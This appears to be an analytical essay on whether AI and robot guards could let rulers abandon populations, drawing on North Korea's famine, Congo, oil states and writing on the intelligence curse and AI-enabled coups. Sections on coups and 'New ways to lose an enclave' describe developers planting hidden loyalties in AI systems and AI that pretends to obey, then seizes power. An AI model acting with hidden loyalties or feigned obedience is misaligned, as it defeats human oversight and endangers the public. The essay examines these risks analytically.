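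Some evidence supports this claim. Most refugees said that rations had stopped by 1995. North Korea's government made donors unload food on the west coast and did not agree to direct shipments to the east until May 1997. Over 1997 and 1998, eastern ports handled about 18 per cent of the World Food Programme's aid, although roughly a third of the population lived in the east. The Nautilus Institute's *Famine in North Korea* also concludes that some provinces lost their state grain and later did not get aid.

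But the government may have been unable to feed the north-east. Trains lacked power, the region's own harvest had failed, and farmers elsewhere were hiding grain because the state had cut their rations. About half the maize crop of 1996, some 1.3 million tonnes, went missing. The government's own figures for November 1997 don't show a clear division between west and east. Pyongyang received 9.9 kilograms of grain per person that month. The eastern provinces of South Hamgyong and Kangwon received 6.7 and 5.6, but Ryanggang, which Natsios lists among the abandoned provinces, received 9.5. However, some aid was reaching the east by then, and the government had reasons to adjust its numbers. There is good evidence that the government favoured Pyongyang, but weaker evidence that it ordered a complete cut-off.

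Estimates of deaths in the North Korean famine of the 1990s differ by a factor of ten. North Korean officials reported 220,000. Natsios put the toll at 2 to 3 million, based partly on interviews that Johns Hopkins University researchers held with 440 refugees from North Hamgyong, in the far north-east. The death rate in the refugees' households averaged 4.3 per cent a year in 1995–97, against 0.55 per cent for North Korea in the 1993 census. About 12 per cent of the people in these households died over the three years. Applying that share to the 20 million people outside Pyongyang and the army gives about 2.4 million deaths. This is probably an overestimate, because families who flee a famine are likely to have suffered more than their neighbours, and the north-east was among the worst-hit regions.

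In *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, Goodkind and West (2001) used the same population model to estimate about 237,000 deaths from official death rates and 2.6 million from refugees' rates. They preferred a range of about 600,000 to 1 million, based on a survey of malnourished children and death rates from China's famine of 1958–61. In *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012) used the censuses of those two years to estimate 240,000 to 420,000 deaths. The censuses cover the whole country rather than a few hundred refugees, but they come from a government that had reason to hide the deaths. The estimates range from about 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent of a population of about 22 million.

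The government kept policing these people without providing services. It required permits for travel, detained people who left home without one, and posted soldiers to guard the maize. It also disapproved of private markets, although by the late 1990s 39 per cent of people in the refugee survey relied mainly on markets for food and only 6 per cent on rations. Part of the harm came from stopping people from moving and trading, so a ruler who had simply withdrawn might have killed fewer of them.

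The government survived the famine. Natsios reports that in 1995 secret police uncovered a coup plot by officers in Hamhung, the city hit hardest by the famine. The plotters never acted, and the government disbanded their corps. Natsios considered the army the only serious threat to Kim Jong Il, because so many soldiers had lost relatives. Automated force would have removed that threat, but Kim's family stayed in power without it and still ruled a quarter of a century later. North Korea was an unusually controlled society, and foreign food helped to end the famine, but the case shows that a ruler can stay in power after hundreds of thousands of subjects die.

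The physical damage was partly reversible. Smith (2016) finds that by the mid-2010s severe wasting, a sign of famine, was less common in North Korea than in other low-income countries.

### Cities and farms

The Congo survey of 2006–07 found lower death rates in cities than in some rural districts, even though city dwellers rely on pumped water and imported food. Two districts of Kinshasa had 1.1 and 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people a month and central Kisangani had 1.0, all below the African average. The rural districts of Kunda and Ankoro had 4.1 and 7.1. Some remote districts did as well as the cities, and Kinshasa was the seat of government, but the results show that poor city dwellers do not always fare worse than farmers when a state fails them. Traders still brought food to Congo's cities, and people there lived closer to private clinics and aid workers.

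North Korea's industrial cities fared much worse. South Korean researchers interviewed nearly 1,700 refugees, and almost nine in ten of those who answered said that the famine had been worse in the cities than in the countryside. Farmers could hide part of the harvest or plant secret plots in the mountains. City workers had only their wages, and at market prices a month's pay bought about a kilogram of maize. But farming was not a reliable protection. Among the refugees' relatives, 24 per cent of farmers had died, more than the 18 per cent of manual workers. The jobless did worst, at 46 per cent. (Few farmers' families were in the sample, and refugees are not typical.)

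A city can survive without a government as long as food can get in and people can pay for it. Two million people eating 450 grams of grain a day need 900 tonnes, which 45 large trucks can carry. Traders would supply that much if they expected customers. Water is harder to supply. At 15 litres a person a day, a common emergency minimum, the city needs 30,000 tonnes, or 1,500 truckloads. If the pumps stop, people will drink from rivers and shallow wells, and cholera may follow within weeks. Many would leave for the countryside, where they would compete with farmers for land and food.

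In the imagined country, the ruler keeps the dam that powers the pumps and the port through which the city imports its grain. If the ruler reserves both for the enclaves, people in the abandoned city would probably die sooner and in larger numbers than subsistence farmers, who never relied on either. Machines in the enclaves may also have taken the jobs that would have paid for food. The ruler could prevent many of these deaths without governing the city, by selling it electricity and letting grain ships unload.

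## Arguments that AI would make neglect possible or lasting

All the rulers described so far needed human guards, and most needed some human workers. Several writers on AI argue that future rulers could do without both. Some expect a police state rather than neglect, but they give reasons why a ruler might stop serving most people and why those people might be unable to resist.

The economist Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, imagined rich people living in fortified compounds behind robot armies. His version for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, argues that because guns are cheap and easy to learn, armies have for centuries needed large numbers of ordinary people, and rulers have had to win them over. Once autonomous drones cost less than infantry, a few people could hold power against everyone else. In Smith's scenario, robots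 guard all the farms and mines, and the people outside go hungry. This is harsher than neglect in the strict sense, which would leave people free to farm. By 2025 drones were causing most of the daily casualties in Ukraine, as Smith noted in *The future of war is the future of society* (Asia Times, 2025), though people were still piloting them.

### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the economic argument that states and large companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can use votes or revolt to threaten those in power. A state that depends on taxes builds schools, roads and courts because these make people more productive.

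Suppose AI can do nearly every job better than a person and for less money. Companies would stop hiring, wages would disappear, and the state would tax the owners of the AI instead of workers. Schools would still cost money but would no longer produce taxpayers. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but parents without incomes could not pay one, and the state would have no financial reason to.

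Drago and Laine named their idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect the AI version to be worse. An oil state still needs people in its oilfields, army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI might replace those people, and it does not run out. But an oilfield keeps most of its value if left alone for five years, whereas a data centre with five-year-old chips may have lost its customers. A ruler who relied on income from computing would have to keep reinvesting, which would leave less money for both guards and schools.

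Oil states have a mixed record. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Oman, given its record on child survival. Drago and Laine are more careful, and quote Eibl and Hertog's contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Their Congo example is less convincing, because the $24 trillion of minerals they mention is still in the ground, mining provides only about a third of state revenue, and long wars have also made people poor.

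They see two main ways to escape the curse. One is to have good institutions first. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. The other is to keep human work at the centre of the economy, which would be difficult if AI did the work better. They doubt that fear of revolt would help as it did in Oman, because rulers can take back what they have given, AI could spot nearly all major plots and drones could defeat an uprising. Oman kept its services for decades after its revolt ended, but its sultan still depended on human soldiers and officials.

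The intelligence curse would explain why a ruler stops paying for schools, but not why the ruler withdraws from an area altogether. In the worked example, that decision depended on the cost of force.

### Neglect that nobody chooses

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any ruler planning it. It holds that economies and states have served people fairly well mainly because neither could run without them. A government whose soldiers come from the population cannot treat people too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. AI would weaken these limits, and a state that could predict unrest might stop a protest before it had any effect. States would adopt AI because their rivals were doing so and because machines cost less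 than officials, take no bribes and build no power bases.

In the milder version of this future, people lose influence but may live quite well, with less crime and more efficient public services. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford even necessities. In the imagined country, the data centre might pay 20 cents for a unit of electricity while the abandoned city's waterworks could afford only 5. A dam operator who sold to the highest bidder would cut off power to the city's pumps, even though nobody had decided to abandon the city.

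Kulveit and colleagues believe that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit. But the limit was already weak. North Korea's government outlived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Mobutu stayed in office for years after social spending in Zaire had fallen to almost nothing. Rulers' dependence on their people has therefore protected those people less than the argument assumes, and losing that protection might change less in the worst-governed countries than in well-governed ones.

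Voters might notice the danger and secure a share of the new wealth while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that replace workers would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They identify a danger, but they do not estimate how quickly either process would happen, so it remains unclear whether voters would act in time.

### Replacing the ruler's supporters

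Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write most directly about force in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is better than top human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Anyone who seizes power today has to persuade some soldiers to join and the rest not to interfere, but a leader whose machines obeyed no one else would not have to persuade anyone. The head of an AI company could also give its systems a hidden loyalty, which each generation would build into the next until it reached the army's robots.

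Once in power, such a ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and then replace the allies who had helped with the coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this kind of rule could last indefinitely.

They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A guard post needs cover for 8,760 hours a year, so if a robot could do the job, the yearly cost would fall from about $158,000 to less than $9,000. Five human guards, enough to cover one post, would cost $25,000 at the $5,000 each in Congo's budget for mine guards. This is far cheaper than a robot at the current price, but more expensive than one at the mass-produced price. A robot also would not mutiny over pay.

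The coup argument is about keeping power, and a ruler with enough loyal robots to hold every town might choose to hold them all. The argument also applies best to countries that lead in AI. The ruler of a copper-exporting country would probably have to import the machines, and might never know who really controlled them.

### Could robots just secure the mines?

People on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI, have argued about whether machines could hold even the enclaves. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, the post that started the exchange, appeared during the 2026 war with Iran. It argues that states may soon be able to build military power without popular support, because robots will follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. Rulers have often recruited police from a different ethnic group than the local population so that sympathy would not restrain them,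 and autonomous weapons would give rulers a whole army without that sympathy. Mass protests might then become easy to ignore, though a single hacker or saboteur could still do great damage.

One commenter objected that the hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept it, since an occupier can draw very little from a modern economy without their cooperation. A defender of the post answered that the ruler would no longer want their cooperation, and that the robots would only need to secure the mines and other resources for making more robots. The first commenter replied that "no amount of robots" could do this amid a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone.

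There is a good case that a ruler could hold a site with automated force if the site is small and its supplies bypass the population. Guards need local help to find rebels in a town, but not to notice someone crossing a cleared strip of land. Angola's offshore oil kept funding the government's war while its enemy held much of the interior. If machines also did most of the work inside, the site would need less food and water, and few people inside would have relatives outside. People outside could do little against a ruler they hated if they couldn't reach anything valuable.

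The critic's best point is that the attackers choose the target. They can bring down a pylon, block the railway or shoot at a repair crew without capturing the mine or even wanting it, so the ruler has to protect the pylons, railway and crews every night. In Turkana, Kenya, residents stopped an oil operation by blocking a road. A ruler who responds by clearing a wider strip of land is displacing people, which the critic had already accepted might work.

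The farther away an attacker can do damage, the more people the ruler would have to displace. The imagined country has about 30 people per square kilometre, so the 1,500 square kilometres of sites and guarded strip would hold about 45,000. But in Ukraine, drones and artillery make the ground deadly for 20 to 25 kilometres from the front, according to the military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Smith quotes in Asia Times. Clearing 20 kilometres on each side of the 600-kilometre route would displace about 720,000 people, and more if people had settled near the railway, as they usually do.

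Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on whether the ruler would be willing to kill or displace people. Some rulers have been, as in the oilfields of Sudan and the hills of Burma, and machines that always follow orders would make it easier for such rulers to kill or displace people.

The ruler could also pay people to leave the route alone. The critic expected rational opponents to settle, especially where the weaker side can destroy what the stronger side wants. Giving $500 a year to each of the 720,000 people within 20 kilometres of the route would cost $360 million a year. Fencing the route at the price of the Gaza barrier would cost as much as 55 years of these payments. The other 14 million people would get nothing, and some of them might attack the railway to get paid too.

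### Old causes of collapse

Automation would remove some of the dangers that brought down earlier rulers and leave others much as they were.

| Danger | Where it occurred | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Guards desert or mutiny | Zaire, Syria, Sierra Leone | Mostly removes it, but technicians and commanders can still change sides |
| Hired guards leave | Sierra Leone | Weakens it, because the ruler can own the machines, though repair firms can leave |
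| A foreign patron withdraws | Zaire, Syria | Weakens it if the patron sent troops; leaves it if the patron sent fuel or parts |
| Enemies cut supply routes | Mali | Weakens it slightly, because fewer people inside need food |
| A rival builds an army on ungoverned land | Morocco, Syria | Weakens it if drones can find and strike the rival's camps; the rival may have drones too |
| Neighbouring states arm the rival | Angola, Zaire, Sierra Leone | Leaves it |
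| Income runs out | Sierra Leone | Leaves it |
| The ruler misjudges the danger | Gaza | Uncertain: sensors collect more information, but commanders may trust them too much |

Reliable guards would not have saved every ruler. Mobutu faced a coalition of neighbouring states, and in a future war such states would have automated forces of their own. Sierra Leone's president needed money to pay mercenaries and would also have needed it to run robots.

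### New ways to lose an enclave

A ruler could lose control of the machines. Forethought describes how hackers, or a developer who had built in a secret loyalty, could turn an automated army against its owner. Human armies usually fall apart unit by unit, and even Assad's took twelve days to collapse, but thousands of drones running the same software could change sides in a minute. Mobutu made a joint mutiny less likely by setting his units against one another, and a ruler could try the same by buying machines from several suppliers that did not share software. That would cost more, and might leave the ruler with several small armies that work badly together.

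The machines might also act on goals that nobody gave them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI could help a coup succeed while only pretending to obey, then later take power for itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that as AI takes over military work, operations will become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because their machines will feel no loyalty or honour and more of their citizens will be redundant and angry. The danger from the machines seems real, but angry citizens threaten a ruler only if they can reach something that matters to the ruler. And if a hacker, a developer or an AI system took over the enclaves, the people outside might still get nothing.

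Most rulers would also depend on foreign chips and parts. Smith suggests that China may be the only country to have mastered every part of the drone supply chain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group could control them all. A ruler under embargo would not fall at once. If a fifth of the drones wore out each year, about half would still be flying after three years, and stored parts could extend that. But a supplier might be able to disable the drones remotely. Dependence on foreign supplies gives foreign governments a great deal of power over an enclave ruler, though they may not use it on behalf of the hinterland. Oil companies stayed in Angola and Equatorial Guinea even though those governments neglected their people.

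A commenter on the LessWrong post names succession as one of several old weaknesses of concentrated rule, along with advisers who flatter the leader, a loss of expertise and powerful subordinates. When a ruler with a human army dies, the generals can bargain over who comes next. With an automated army, whoever obtains the commands may gain control of the whole force at once. This could make an orderly succession easier, since the heir would not have to win over any generals, but it would also give rivals more to gain from murdering the ruler. Machines might also keep following a dead ruler's instructions. The fence could then remain after everyone who wanted it had gone, and an heir who hoped to reopen the clinics, as Qaboos did in Oman, might be unable to change the orders.

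People in unwatched territory could also make dangerous weapons. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond imagines a fragmented United States after 2040. Secure cities scan vehicles for contraband, test their waste water for engineered germs and keep weapons ready for drone swarms, and few people leave except to travel between secure zones. The neglect in this scenario results from a government too slow to cope with AI, not from a ruler's choice. But an enclave ruler would face the same problem, because fences would not keep out an infection.

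Machines cannot catch a disease, and the few thousand people in the enclaves could isolate themselves during an epidemic. The greater danger to the ruler may come from abroad, since an epidemic that began in the hinterland could spread to countries with far more people to lose. Their governments might insist that the ruler monitor the hinterland for disease, or invade to do it themselves. In Hammond's scenario, strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. A hinterland without reliable electricity would be a poor place for a laboratory, but an abandoned city might still have trained scientists and working generators.

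### If governing became almost free

AI could make administration so cheap that a ruler would have little reason to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to analyse data continuously, apply policies consistently and eventually cost less than human officials. In the worked example, governing became the ruler's best choice once services were cheap enough.

The reply is that a program may diagnose malaria for a fraction of a cent, but the patient still needs the drug and a phone to ask for it. Under this argument, then, the government would mostly give advice, which would still be better than nothing.

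AI would also make administration cheap for people other than the ruler. Villagers with a solar panel and a freely available AI model could get lessons and medical advice without the ruler, so neglect would harm them less. An armed group could use the same software to keep tax records and pay its fighters. This would make neglect more dangerous to the ruler, and give a ruler worried about rivals a further reason to govern or police the hinterland.

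### If the ruler was too afraid to leave people alone

Peter Frase's essay *Four Futures* describes a progression from neglect to killing. In the darkest of the four futures, machines do the work but resources are too scarce for everyone to live like the rich. The rich can buy off the poor, but that encourages further demands. They can retreat into guarded enclaves, but Frase calls this an "unstable equilibrium" because the guards may eventually fail to hold the crowd back. The remaining option is to exterminate the poor. In Frase's later book of the same name, as Szetela quotes it, the poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience" once the rich no longer need their labour.

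Surveillance would be a less extreme response. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments repress opponents pre-emptively and control movement. It finds similar features under very different governments and concludes that such systems need not be very accurate or advanced. A nervous ruler could therefore start watching the hinterland without waiting for better technology.

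One reply is that surveillance works best on people who use bank cards, phones and government offices. People in a district without these leave few records, so a ruler would have to rely mostly on aircraft and satellites, which can find a training camp but can't detect people plotting in private. Watching from above is compatible with neglect as long as the ruler acts only when someone threatens an enclave, but it becomes policing when the ruler starts to strike every gathering that looks suspicious.

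Extermination also has risks for the ruler. An attempt to kill 15 million people would give survivors a strong reason to attack and neighbouring states a reason to arm them. A frightened ruler might find it safer to let people farm in peace. But that reasoning holds only while killing remains difficult and risky, and the machines that protect an enclave could make it less so. Fear threatens lasting neglect more than cheap administration does, because the ruler has to keep believing that the people outside are harmless. A single attack could change that belief, and the ruler would already have the weapons to kill them.

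### If the ruler could easily afford to be generous

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could produce enough to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. If world output reached $1,000 trillion a year, roughly nine times its present level, giving $5,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $40 trillion, or 4 per cent of the total. Today it would take more than a third of world output. People with only a little sympathy for strangers might be willing to pay 4 per cent.

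However, the person who controls the territory might not own the wealth. Giving $5,000 a year to each of the 15 million people in the imagined hinterland would cost $75 billion a year. If the enclaves earned $10 billion, spending all of it would provide only about $670 a person. Foreigners could pay the whole $75 billion with less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of world output, but only if the ruler let the aid in.

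Drago and Laine argue that competition would also discourage states from paying all their people an income, because a state that did so could fall behind those that did not. How far it fell behind would depend on how growth works. If two states start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year while the other gives 4 per cent of its output to its people and grows by 19.2 per cent, the second would be about 18 per cent smaller after thirty years. That difference would matter little to a ruler whose only enemies were villagers, though it might matter in a war between equals.

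Kulveit and colleagues reply that if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy, $5,000 might buy much less food than it does today. Smith doubts that rich people with robot armies would agree to pay the taxes. Experience partly supports this doubt, because Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person but treated their people very differently. Greater wealth would make generosity easier, but it would not make it more attractive to rulers like Equatorial Guinea's.

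### What analogies and scenarios can establish

Most of these writers argue by analogy, and so do their opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that optimists often compare AI to earlier waves of automation, which destroyed some jobs but created others. The comparison with the industrial revolution suggests that people will find new work, while the comparison with oil suggests that rulers will stop needing them. The choice between these analogies depends on whether people will still be able to do anything that AI cannot do better and more cheaply. If they can, the comparison with oil is much weaker.

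Oil states are evidence of how rulers behave when they no longer need taxpayers. But every oil state has had soldiers, so their history is not evidence of how rulers would behave if they no longer needed soldiers either. This gap matters a great deal because fear of the population and of the army was part of what restrained those rulers.

According to the P2P Foundation's *Book of the day*, Frase calls the method of *Four Futures* "deliberately hyperbolic" and describes the futures as simplified models. A scenario can show that several developments could occur together and what each would require. It gives little indication of how likely they are, and vivid details can make an unlikely story seem more plausible. Lasting neglect might require that AI income replaces taxes, machines replace guards, the hinterland stays harmless, the ruler feels no pity and no foreign power intervenes. If each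 condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be only about 17 per cent. But the world has nearly 200 states, so lasting neglect could still happen somewhere even if it is unlikely under any one ruler.

Drago and Laine expect states to become more like Norway and Saudi Arabia as AI companies replace workers as the main source of taxes. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022. People could check this prediction, but revenue alone would not show whether states neglect their people, because Norway takes good care of its people. A better test would track spending on schools and clinics in the same countries over time, to see whether it falls as the share of revenue from people's work falls.
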